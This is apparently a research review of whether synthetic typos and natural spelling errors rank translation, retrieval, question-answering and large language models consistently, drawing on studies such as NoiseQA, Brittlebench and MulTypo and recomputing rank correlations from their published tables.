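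The difference in noise level probably explains why the two tests rank the models differently. The retrained version scores 4.02 points lower than plain BERT on clean questions, but it loses only 3.01 points to synthetic errors, while plain BERT loses 10.23. If losses are proportional to the word error rate, the two versions score the same at a rate of about 13%, between the natural test's 7% and the synthetic test's 24%. A synthetic test at the natural noise level would probably have favoured plain BERT, as the natural test did.

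This comparison is closer to how developers use a synthetic benchmark, since they often have to choose between versions of one model with similar clean scores. NoiseQA's evidence for the proxy claim comes from models up to 12.7 points apart on clean text. It supports using synthetic noise to separate models that far apart, where a clean test would usually work as well, and it reasonably suggests that RoBERTa is more robust than BERT. It doesn't establish whether synthetic and natural errors rank drops in score the same way, and for similar models it provides one clear case in which heavy synthetic noise led to the wrong choice. This narrower reading is consistent with the advice in the NoiseQA repository, where Ravichander and colleagues allow synthetic noise for validation during development but recommend a natural test set for the final evaluation whenever one is available.

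## Evidence from machine translation and search

NoiseQA's claim that synthetic noise can guide the choice of a model rests on four question-answering systems. Researchers in machine translation and search have also tested the same systems on both synthetic and natural errors. Their work can show when the two kinds of test agree and what makes them disagree, but not how current models rank, because nearly all of it predates 2025 and covers systems that newer ones have replaced.

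These studies are relevant to two separate claims that are easy to confuse. The first is rank agreement, meaning that synthetic and natural tests rank systems in the same order. The second is training transfer, meaning that training a system on synthetic errors helps it handle natural ones.

### Early translation systems

Belinkov and Bisk compared three systems that translate into English. They trained one of them, charCNN, on transcripts of TED talks, which were also the test material. It builds each word from its letters. The other two came ready-trained: char2char reads single characters and Nematus reads fragments of words. The human errors in this test are transplanted misspellings. The scores are in BLEU:

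| Language | System | Clean | Swapped letters | Keyboard errors | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German | char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German | Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech | charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech | char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech | Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

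In German, both synthetic tests rank the systems in the same order as the human misspellings do (tau = 1.0). The clean scores have a tau of only 0.33 because they rank Nematus above char2char. In Czech, both synthetic tests reverse the order found on human misspellings (tau = −1.0), and the clean scores again have a tau of 0.33.

Neither result is strong evidence. With three systems, two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six and be exact opposites just as often. The Czech scores on human misspellings also span only 1.68 BLEU on a test of about 1,000 sentences, so their order is uncertain.

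The noise levels also differ greatly. The keyboard program altered every word, while the misspellings replaced about half. Nematus lost 28.24 of its 29.65 points to Czech keyboard errors, so the size of its drop mostly reflects its clean score. If we rank the systems by drop, tau for both synthetic tests is 1.0 in German and 0.33 in Czech.

### Training on synthetic errors

Belinkov and Bisk also retrained charCNN on noisy text. In German and Czech, as in French, training on keyboard errors did not improve scores on human misspellings. The German score went from 14.02 to 13.88 and the Czech score from 10.20 to 10.16. Training on the misspellings themselves raised the scores to 34.59 and 21.64. Training on human misspellings did not help with keyboard errors either. The French system trained this way scored 6.61 on keyboard errors, below the 8.26 of the system trained on clean text.

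The retrained systems also provide a test of rank agreement. On French keyboard errors, the version trained on keyboard errors beats the one trained on misspellings by 38.88 to 6.61, but it loses by 19 points on human misspellings. The comparison covers ten versions of charCNN, one trained on clean text and nine on various kinds of noise. Across these versions, tau between the keyboard test and the human misspellings is 0.20 in French, −0.02 in German and 0.20 in Czech. As with the retrained versions of BERT in NoiseQA, the synthetic test favours systems trained on the same kind of error.

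Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, had more success. During training, they gave each word a 10% chance of a missing letter and the same chance of an extra letter, a wrong letter or a swap, which left 60% of words clean. They then tested on transplanted misspellings from the same sources that Belinkov and Bisk had used. These are the German results:

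| Words misspelt in the test | BLEU, trained on clean text | BLEU, trained on synthetic errors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.44% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| 9.72% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| 39.36% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |

At the highest noise levels, the gain was 7.95 BLEU in French and 2.27 in Czech. But the gains are large only when many words are misspelt. If we interpolate linearly between the first two rows, the German systems score the same when about 1.8% of words are misspelt, and the one trained on clean text is better below that rate. At about 7%, the error rate of NoiseQA's typists, the gain would be about 2 BLEU.

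Karpukhin and colleagues may have succeeded where Belinkov and Bisk had not because they trained on different kinds of error. When they trained on one kind at a time, missing letters raised the German score by 4.90 BLEU, extra letters by 2.51 and swaps by 1.55, while wrong letters lowered it by 0.50. Belinkov and Bisk had used swaps, shuffles and wrong letters, but not missing or extra letters. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that missing and extra letters help because they change the distances between the other letters, which forces the system to rely less on exact positions. The two studies also used different systems and different amounts of noise, which may also explain part of the difference in results.

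The same training hardly affected the translation of Reddit posts. On MTNT, a set of posts with professional translations, the BLEU score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues link this to the low rate of spelling errors in the posts. Reddit posts stand out mostly for their new words, names, loose grammar and emoticons. Many of their odd spellings are deliberate short forms, such as *catho* for *catholique*, which random edits rarely produce. The researchers call the result preliminary because they tried few kinds of training noise.

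Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate Reddit text more closely for French-to-English translation. They added letter edits, stray function words, swear words and emoticons to clean training text, at rates based on MTNT. Further training on this text lowered the score on Reddit posts from 14.42 to 13.53 BLEU. The score rose to 20.49 when they instead passed clean sentences through translation systems trained on Reddit posts, which made the sentences informal as well as noisy. That method needs real Reddit text to create its noise, so it does not show that a system can do without natural data.

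The claim in the title of Karpukhin and colleagues' paper therefore holds for misspellings but not for everything researchers call natural noise. A benchmark of natural social media posts may contain too few typos to check a synthetic typo benchmark against.

### Larger models and social media text

In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) tested four translation systems. OPUS is a family of small models that each translate one language pair, NLLB is a larger model that covers 202 languages, Tower is a language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is an older general-purpose language model. They added swapped letters, missing letters, doubled letters or keyboard errors to between 10% and 100% of words. They measured quality with COMET, an automatic metric trained to judge translations, and fitted a line to each system's losses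 to estimate how many points it would lose if every word had an error.

For natural noise, Peters and Martins used tweets that annotators had rewritten in standard spelling. About 7% to 9% of the words needed changing. The tweets have no reference translations, so they translated the original and corrected versions and used an automatic judge to rate each translation against the corrected tweet. The loss on tweets is the difference between the two ratings.

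| System | English to German: clean COMET | Lost to swaps | Lost on tweets | German to English: clean COMET | Lost to swaps | Lost on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | 73.61 | 6.54 | 88.24 | 65.80 | 4.04 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | 22.45 | 2.73 | 89.31 | 18.20 | 2.70 |
| Tower | 88.21 | 19.42 | 1.74 | 89.62 | 28.54 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | 3.89 | 1.15 | 89.64 | 4.36 | 1.32 |

Peters and Martins conclude that systems that are robust to synthetic errors also do better on social media text. That holds at the extremes, since OPUS loses the most and GPT-3.5 the least throughout the table, but the synthetic tests often get the order of the middle systems wrong. Of the eight comparisons with the tweets (four kinds of edit in two translation directions), three give the same ranking (tau = 1.0). In the other five, NLLB and Tower change places (tau = 0.67).

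The clean scores are a better guide to the losses on tweets. In both directions, the system with the higher clean score always loses less on tweets, although GPT-3.5 and Tower are practically tied from German to English. Synthetic noise did show how much more fragile OPUS is than the other systems, which the clean scores don't show, but it exaggerated the difference. From English to German, OPUS loses 19 times as many points as GPT-3.5 to swaps, but just under 6 times as many on tweets. This comparison is rough because the two losses come from different automatic judges.

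The ranking on tweets is not entirely certain either. Peters and Martins also measured how much of a translation's wording stays the same when the tweet has its original spelling instead of corrected spelling. By that measure, Tower ranks last for German-to-English translation, behind OPUS.

They then scored the systems on Reddit posts from MTNT. These posts have no corrected versions, so the systems can be ranked only by their scores. GPT-3.5 comes first in both directions, followed by Tower, NLLB and OPUS. An earlier estimate put misspellings at 2.18% of the English words in the posts. At that rate, the fitted lines for all four kinds of edit predict the Reddit order from English to French, but so do the clean scores alone.

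Further results suggest that exposure to Reddit text matters more here than robustness to typos. In English-to-French translation, extra training on Reddit posts raised OPUS's COMET score from 77.51 to 79.37, slightly above the 79.20 that NLLB scored without such training, even though OPUS loses about three times as many points as NLLB to swaps, missing letters and keyboard errors.

The other result concerns automatic spelling correction. Running the text through a neural corrector before translation raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points when at least half the words contained synthetic errors. On Reddit posts, the same corrector lowered the score from 77.51 to 76.41. Someone who used the synthetic test to decide whether to add the corrector would have made the wrong choice for Reddit. Damage to clean text can't explain the drop, because the corrector never lowered scores on ordinary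 clean sentences by more than 0.11 points.

### Errors in the translation prompt

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, put errors into instructions such as "Translate this from German to English", rather than into the text to be translated. They tested six language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared random typos with spelling errors modelled on a study of what native speakers and learners write. A program generated both kinds of error, so the study compares two synthetic tests, one more realistic than the other.

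The correlation between translation quality and the damaged prompt's similarity to the original was 0.77 for random errors and 0.49 for errors modelled on human patterns. Schmidtová and colleagues take this as a sign that models tolerate realistic errors better. This is weak support, because a correlation measures how closely quality follows the damage, not how many points a model loses. The random errors also went up to an error on every letter, while the modelled errors stopped at a 40% chance per letter, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation by itself.

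When the researchers read the outputs, they found that scores often fell because the model added comments or repeated the source sentence, while the translation itself stayed much the same. Typos in an instruction can therefore test whether a model follows instructions, which is a different skill from translating misspelt text. The study gives results for individual models only as plots, with no table from which to calculate rank agreement.

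### Spoken search questions

A search system has to find relevant passages before they can be used to answer a question. A dense retriever converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers most closely match the question's.

Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, tested three versions of one dense retriever on 700 questions from Google's search logs. A synthetic American voice read the questions for one test, and four people with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents read them for the other. The same speech recogniser transcribed both sets of recordings. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top five passages contained the answer. The clean scores are for the full test set from which the 700 questions came.

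| Extra training | Clean | Synthetic voice | Human voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.26 | 38.88 | 16.64 |
| Keyboard typos | 67.47 | 46.91 | 24.82 |
| Synthetic speech errors | 66.67 | 55.38 | 29.98 |

The three versions rank in the same order on synthetic and human voices, and the two rankings still match if the retriever returns 20 or 100 passages. The synthetic voice predicted the human-voice ranking better than the clean scores did, since the clean scores put the typo-trained version first. Two rankings of three versions would match by chance one time in six, but the gaps here are fairly large. Even the smallest gap on human voices, 5.16 points, is about two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

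The synthetic voice greatly understated the problem, as all three versions scored at least 22 points lower with human voices. Accent is part of the reason, as in NoiseQA. The recogniser got about 40% of words wrong with the human readers, against 21% with the synthetic voice on the full test set.

Training on synthetic speech raised scores by 16.5 points with the synthetic voice and 13.3 with human voices, so Sidiropoulos and colleagues seem too harsh about the gain when they say that such training does not generalise well to human speech. Their claim is fair about the remaining loss, because if the clean score on the 700 questions was near 66, the training recovered about 60% of the loss with the synthetic voice and only about 27% with human voices.

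### Real mistyped queries

The best evidence for rank agreement in this older work comes from DL-Typo, a small set of real search queries. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers on Queries*, took 60 mistyped queries from a large search engine's log and corrected them to make clean versions. Users made these errors during their own searches rather than in an artificial copying task. However, the set can only include typos that someone could work out how to correct, and it doesn't measure how common mistyped queries are.

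Zhuang and Zuccon also explain that a single typo can do so much harm because BERT splits text into fragments from a fixed list. The list includes *information* as one fragment, but BERT breaks *infromation* into *in*, *fr*, *oma* and *tion*, so the retriever receives a very different input. CharacterBERT, a variant that builds each word from its letters, avoids this split.

Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, scored ten retrievers on DL-Typo and on a synthetic test. They used BERT and CharacterBERT, each with five training methods. One method used only clean queries. The others added synthetic typos, and three of those also taught the retriever to treat a misspelt query like its correct form:

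- Contrastive training moves the two forms of a query closer together.
- Self-teaching makes the retriever score passages alike for both forms.
- Dual self-teaching extends this to matching passages with queries, which helps keep a misspelt query apart from unrelated ones.

The synthetic test has 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark. A program put one typo into a query. Tasawong and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. The synthetic scores depend on how high the first relevant passage appears in the top ten, while the DL-Typo scores depend on the quality of the whole top ten. Both sets of scores are multiplied by 100 here.

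| Encoder | Training | Synthetic score | Real score | Synthetic drop | Real drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | clean queries only | 14.3 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 40.6 |
| CharacterBERT | clean queries only | 16.2 | 26.8 | 15.9 | 37.5 |
| BERT | typos | 22.7 | 39.8 | 10.7 | 28.4 |
| BERT | typos, contrastive | 23.4 | 38.7 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| BERT | typos, self-teaching | 23.7 | 39.2 | 9.6 | 28.5 |
| CharacterBERT | typos | 25.8 | 41.4 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
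| BERT | typos, dual self-teaching | 26.0 | 43.2 | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| CharacterBERT | typos, contrastive | 26.3 | 46.6 | 6.7 | 21.1 |
| CharacterBERT | typos, self-teaching | 27.4 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| CharacterBERT | typos, dual self-teaching | 28.8 | 52.9 | 4.4 | 14.4 |

Of the 45 pairs of models, 42 have the same order by score, so tau is 0.87. For drops, 43 pairs agree and tau is 0.91. Both are far above 0.51, the threshold for significance with ten unrelated models. Two other measures of search quality on the real queries give taus of 0.78 and 0.87 for scores and 0.82 and 1.00 for drops.

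This agreement passes tests that the NoiseQA result could not. The clean scores do not predict the retrievers' order on real typos, with a tau of −0.05 for the corrected DL-Typo queries and 0.13 for the clean MS MARCO queries. The ten retrievers score similarly on clean text, so differences in general ability cannot explain the agreement. The two drops are measured on different queries, so they are not calculated from the same clean scores.

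The design of the synthetic test probably helped. The generator uses types of misspelling found in search logs and adds one typo to each query, in a word of at least three letters that is not a common function word. Every query in both tests contains a mistake, so the noise levels are probably much closer than in NoiseQA or Belinkov and Bisk's experiments.

These results still call for some caution because the ten retrievers are variations on two designs, and eight of them trained on typos from the generator that made the synthetic test. That gives them an advantage over the two that saw only clean queries, but excluding those two barely changes the result: tau is 0.86 for both scores and drops. Sixty queries are also too few to separate similar retrievers. Tasawong and colleagues found that a 6.0-point gap between the best two CharacterBERT versions was statistically significant, but a 3.4-point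 gap between the best two BERT versions was not. The three BERT versions in the middle of the table are within 1.1 points of each other on real queries, and two of the three disagreements by score are between these versions.

It is less clear whether the synthetic test accurately predicts the size of the improvement on real typos. For BERT, dual self-teaching cut the performance drop from synthetic typos by 60% and the drop from real typos by 38% to 42%, depending on the measure. For CharacterBERT, it cut the synthetic drop by 72% and the real one by 54% to 75%.

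### Why training transfer does not establish rank agreement

An experiment on training transfer compares a system with a retrained version of itself. If the retrained version does better on natural errors, it will almost certainly do better on synthetic ones too, and both tests will then rank that pair the same way. This result doesn't show how the tests would rank two retrained versions or two unrelated systems.

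Training on synthetic typos can improve a model's performance on natural typos even if synthetic and natural tests rank models differently. Suppose a model scores 50 on a synthetic test of wrong letters and 60 on natural typos. After training on wrong letters, it scores 80 and 64. If it is trained on missing letters instead, it scores 65 and 70. A developer who relied on the synthetic test would choose the first version, which is 6 points worse on natural typos. Karpukhin and colleagues' results make this mistake plausible, since training on missing letters was their best single method for human misspellings and training on wrong letters was their worst. They did not run a synthetic test, so their study is evidence that training transfers to natural errors, but it doesn't show whether the two kinds of test rank models the same way.

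Synthetic and natural errors can also rank systems the same way even when training on the synthetic errors does not help with the natural ones. Belinkov and Bisk's three German systems ranked in the same order on keyboard errors and human misspellings, yet training charCNN on keyboard errors did not improve its translation of the misspellings. For the rankings to agree, the two tests only have to expose the same relative weaknesses, for instance because one system processes words in a way that any spelling error disrupts. Improving a system through training is harder because it has to learn to handle the particular misspellings it will meet.

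Researchers comparing training methods can answer both questions with little extra work if they score every model version on both synthetic typos and natural errors. They should include versions trained on several kinds of noise and some systems trained on none. If every candidate was trained on the test's own typos, the results cannot show whether the test is fair to systems that were not.

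## What is known for large language models

A limited literature search found no study that ranks many current language models on natural and synthetic typos in the same questions, though one may exist. The search did find partial evidence. Several recent studies compare models' scores on clean text and on synthetic errors. Wu and colleagues tested 22 language models on two sets of natural edits, and Zhao and colleagues tested a single model on transplanted and synthetic errors. These results can show whether synthetic errors change the models' ranking, whether different kinds of error change it in the same way, and whether two natural tests agree.

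### How far synthetic errors change the clean ranking

*Brittlebench* applies 15 kinds of edit to standard multiple-choice tests. Its researchers ranked six open-weight models, three from the Qwen 3 family and three from the Llama family, on each test before and after each edit. A single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. Any change counts towards that figure, however small, and with six models a swap between two neighbours lowers Spearman's rho only to 0.94. The average correlation between the clean and edited rankings is more informative:

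| Edit | Rho, no worked examples in the prompt | Rho, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase with new vocabulary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Spaces before and after the prompt | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Paraphrase with new syntax | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Merged words | 0.83 | 0.94 |
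| Added persona | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| **Typos** | **0.82** | **0.95** |
| Stopwords removed | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Added explanatory paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Added emotional phrase | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| New lines around the prompt | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Typos changed the ranking of models by the equivalent of about three swaps between adjacent models per test without worked examples, and by less than one swap with them. Quotation marks and new lines changed the ranking more than typos did, although they leave every word intact.

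These figures compare model rankings on clean text with rankings on text with synthetic typos. A high correlation means that the typo test adds little to the clean test. A low correlation could mean that the models differ in robustness, or only that the scores are noisy. Neither result shows whether typos that people make would rank the models in the same order as synthetic ones.

The typos in *Brittlebench* are also dense. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being altered, whereas NoiseQA's typists made errors in about 7% of words. In Kodavali and Singh's tests, Phi fell behind Gemma only when about half the words had typos, so some of the ranking changes in *Brittlebench* may also appear only at noise levels that few users produce. The changes are probably not caused by questions becoming unanswerable. A language model judge checked 2,400 questions with typos, removed stopwords, or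 merged or split words, and flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 94% of the time.

A more serious limit is that each model answered each version only once, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation in a model's answers. Rerunning the clean test might also have reordered closely matched models. Without knowing how often that would happen, we can't tell how much of the 63% is due to the edits.

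### Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5

*Brittlebench* also covers two commercial models. The table gives each model's average accuracy over six multiple-choice tests without worked examples, and the points it lost to five of the edits. A negative number is a gain. The last row gives Kendall's tau between the drops from typos and the drops from each of the other edits, calculated from the published figures.

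| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos | Stopwords removed | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.05 | 1.47 | 4.64 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 4.28 | 4.56 | 6.49 | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 5.94 | 1.23 | 16.47 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 6.84 | 2.49 | 7.17 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 9.32 | 8.34 | 4.50 | 0.77 | 4.55 |
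| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.99 | 5.49 | 6.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 6.39 | 5.56 | 10.51 | −2.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.32 | 6.15 | 9.42 | 21.61 | −3.23 |
| Tau with typo drops | | | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Claude lost the fewest points to typos and GPT-5 tied for the most. When scores were averaged over the six tests, typos reversed the order of only one pair of models, moving Claude from 2.89 points behind Qwen3-32B to 0.37 ahead. The six open-weight models kept the same order. Rankings changed often within single tests, but these changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

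That stability disappears when the prompt includes worked examples. Qwen3-32B then lost 18.26 points to typos, more than twice as many as any other open-weight model, and fell from first place to fourth. The average rho for single tests was 0.95, which is possible only if most of the drop happened in one or two tests. Each test was run only once, so the drop could be due to a formatting failure that would not recur in a second run.

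The two commercial models' drops are uncertain too. The researchers resampled the six tests at random to estimate how much the average drops depend on the choice of tests. Typos were the most harmful word-level edit for GPT-5, with a 95% interval of 4.08 to 17.22 points for the drop. For Claude, the most harmful was runs of spaces, with an interval of 4.22 to 10.12 points. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and its score on clean text was below that of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. GPT-5's scores probably reflect the prompt and the required answer format as much as its ability.

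Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average drop across typos, removed stopwords and extra spaces only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. These drops are not comparable with those in the table, because this comparison excludes answers that the software could not read and pools all questions instead of weighting each test equally.

Two tests without multiple-choice answers show how much the effect of typos depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-32B scored 65.05 on clean text and Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.75. After word-level edits, they scored about the same, at 50.17 and 50.53. On a programming test, the same edits pushed both models below 2%, largely because the models copied the damaged words into their code, which then failed to run. A ranking on such a test would reflect how literally a model copies its input.

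### Eighteen models on MulTypo

Zhao and colleagues ran MulTypo on 18 open models, with errors in 10%, 40% and 70% of words. They used three sizes each of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The tests covered inference between sentences, two kinds of multiple-choice question, maths problems and translation, in up to 12 languages.

The drop in score depended heavily on the task. At 10% noise, Qwen's score on sentence inference hardly changed. Its score on maths problems fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at 70% noise. Instruction tuning raised scores without making models more robust, and adding worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap between scores on clean and noisy text.

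The nine instruction-tuned models rank in the same order with 10% noise as without it. Their published average scores run from 16.3 to 59.1 with noise, and the clean scores implied by the reported relative drops run from about 18.0 to 61.4. Most of the models' scores are far apart, so typos had little chance to reorder them.

The drops do not follow the same order. The largest Gemma and OLMo models had the smallest relative drops in their families, at 3.7% and 4.3%. In the Qwen family, the small and large models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%.

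The family that looks most robust also depends on the language:

| Relative drop at 10% typos | English | German | Russian | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.0% | 1.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen | 5.6% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| OLMo | 3.0% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 8.6% | 5.9% |

Typos hurt Gemma least in English, where its score rose slightly, Qwen least in Russian, and OLMo least in Bengali. OLMo's Bengali result is misleading because its developers trained it mainly on English and its average on clean Bengali text is only 20.3, so the score had little room to fall. Comparing natural and synthetic typos in English alone could not show which models are robust in other languages.

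### Are different kinds of noise interchangeable?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to the view that every harmless change to a prompt affects models in the same way. If that is right, it does not matter whether a benchmark's typos came from people or a program. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets and ran every question in 24 configurations, which varied the prompt's wording, the number of worked examples, the presence of random strings or tab characters, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

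Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure across models and datasets. Every model scored between 95% and 97% on film reviews, and between 81% and 94% of the answers there never changed. The researchers conclude that robustness comes with mastery of a task and that different kinds of change are "largely equivalent". They suggest that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis.

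None of the 24 configurations contained typos, so extending the conclusion to typos is a guess. The evidence for equivalence also comes from tests of whether each kind of change shifts the average score, and most had no significant effect. These tests don't measure changes in rankings, because a change that helps half the models and hurts the other half could reorder them without moving the average.

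The 92.4% figure has the same weakness as a correlation between noisy scores over a wide range of models. The datasets range from film reviews, where models averaged 97% accuracy, to graduate-level science, where they averaged 45%. Differences that large dominate the fit, and models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model answered 78% of the questions consistently and the smaller one 56%. A model can also be consistent by being wrong in the same way every time. In an older benchmark of questions about tables, reanalysed by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score on financial questions, but its accuracy was 4%.

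The last row of the table for Claude and GPT-5 is a more direct test of whether the edits are interchangeable. If they were, the models that lose most to typos should also lose most to other edits. Tau is 0.40 for removed stopwords and close to zero for the rest, even though all the drops use the same clean scores, which tends to raise tau. With eight models, tau would have to reach 0.64 to be significant, so the true agreement could be moderate. Still, these figures don't support using one kind of noise in place of another to rank models by how much their scores drop.

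Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, provide another comparison. They rewrote English prompts with the grammar and word choice of beginners who speak one of eight other languages, and used MulTypo to add typos. A program made both kinds of change, so the study compares two synthetic tests. These are the results on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, with typos in 70% of words:

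| Model | Clean | Second-language English | Typos | Lost to second-language English | Lost to typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 4.403 | 3.933 | 4.179 | 0.470 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 4.111 | 3.920 | 3.869 | 0.190 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.664 | 3.372 | 3.144 | 0.292 | 0.519 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.540 | 3.241 | 3.072 | 0.299 | 0.468 |

All three columns of scores rank the models in the same order (tau = 1.0), largely because most of the models are far apart on clean text. Tau for the drops in score is −0.33, but four models are too few to establish a negative relationship. ChatGPT's score drops the most on learners' grammar errors and the least on typos.

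Noise can change the ranking of models whose scores are closer. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, ChatGPT led DeepSeek by 0.784 to 0.747 on clean text. DeepSeek led under both kinds of noise, by 0.741 to 0.643 with learners' grammatical errors and by 0.555 to 0.529 with typos.

One result from Liu and colleagues' study looks doubtful. On MMLU, typos in 10% of words lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score by 10.5 points and the other three models' scores by 0.6 to 2.0. Kodavali and Singh found a drop of only 1.8 points for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B at the same rate. LLaMA and Qwen also have the same clean score, 69.2. Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's results to noise having little further effect once performance is low, but an error in the clean score would produce much the same pattern.

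The study is relevant to natural benchmarks because a learner typing a question makes both language errors and typos. On the tests with fixed answers, the two together usually lowered scores more than either alone, but by less than the two separate drops added together. A study in which participants retype correct English captures only the typos.

### One model on transplanted and generated typos

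Of these studies, only Zhao and colleagues' compared error sources directly. They inserted three kinds of error into the same tests at the same rates: naive typos that ignore the keyboard, MulTypo's typos, and misspellings from WikiTypo, the dictionary that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues drew from Wikipedia's edit history. They tested one model, Gemma-3-4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. The averages below combine accuracy with a translation score, so they are only a rough summary.

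| Test | Words with errors | Naive typos | Transplanted misspellings | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tasks | 10% | 49.8 | 51.4 | 53.0 |
| Average of five tasks | 40% | 40.3 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| Average of five tasks | 70% | 32.7 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| Maths problems only | 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Maths problems only | 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Maths problems only | 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

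In Zhao and colleagues' results for five tasks at three noise levels, MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of 15 cases and fell between the other two in only two. This contradicts their description of its effect as generally lying between those of the other two.

This also weakens their guess that models cope well with MulTypo because similar typos appeared in the training data. If familiarity were the reason, the model should do at least as well on misspellings people made on Wikipedia, which most language models train on. It did worse on the Wikipedia misspellings in 13 of the 15 cases.

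Two features of the tests, rather than how realistic the typos are, could explain the difference. MulTypo does not alter numbers, which protects maths problems in particular, and about half of the average gap at 70% comes from maths. Some WikiTypo pairs also differ in meaning, so they can change the meaning of a question.

MulTypo and the transplanted misspellings differ by an average of 1.6 points at 10% noise, the level closest to ordinary typing, and by 8.8 points at 70%. A generator that gives about the right loss at a realistic noise level can therefore be quite inaccurate in a stress test.

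### Twenty-two models on two natural tests

The study by Wu and colleagues comes closest to testing many language models on a natural benchmark. Its edits are real revisions of Wikipedia passages, though most are not typos. On the full test sets, these edits lowered the F1 of 16 older BERT-type models by at most 1.5% of its original value. The study also built two challenge sets from questions that such models failed after the edit, with 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. DeBERTa's relative loss was 0.5% on the full SQuAD 1.1 set and 15.2% on the challenge set drawn from it.

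They ran 22 language models that generate text, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Falcon families, on both challenge sets. Relative drops ranged from 6.4% to 16.7% on the smaller set and from 4.4% to 28.3% on the larger. Wu and colleagues do not compare the two rankings, but their published scores make it possible:

| Quantity | Spearman's rho between the two sets, 22 models |
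|---|---|
| Score on original passages | 0.66 |
| Score on edited passages | 0.62 |
| Drop in points | −0.01 |
| Relative drop | −0.15 |

The two sets agree moderately on which models score well, but not at all on which are fragile. Robustness does not explain their agreement on the edited passages, because they agree slightly more on the original ones. Within each set, the models' scores on the original passages predict their order on the edited ones almost perfectly (rho = 0.96 for the smaller set and 0.98 for the larger).

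Some models change places completely. The ranks below run from 1 for the smallest relative drop to 22 for the largest:

| Model | Relative drop, 234 questions | Rank | Relative drop, 442 questions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 6.4% | 1 | 28.3% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.8% | 2 | 12.2% | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 3 | 6.2% | 4 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 8.1% | 4 | 4.4% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.6% | 20 | 9.6% | 13 |
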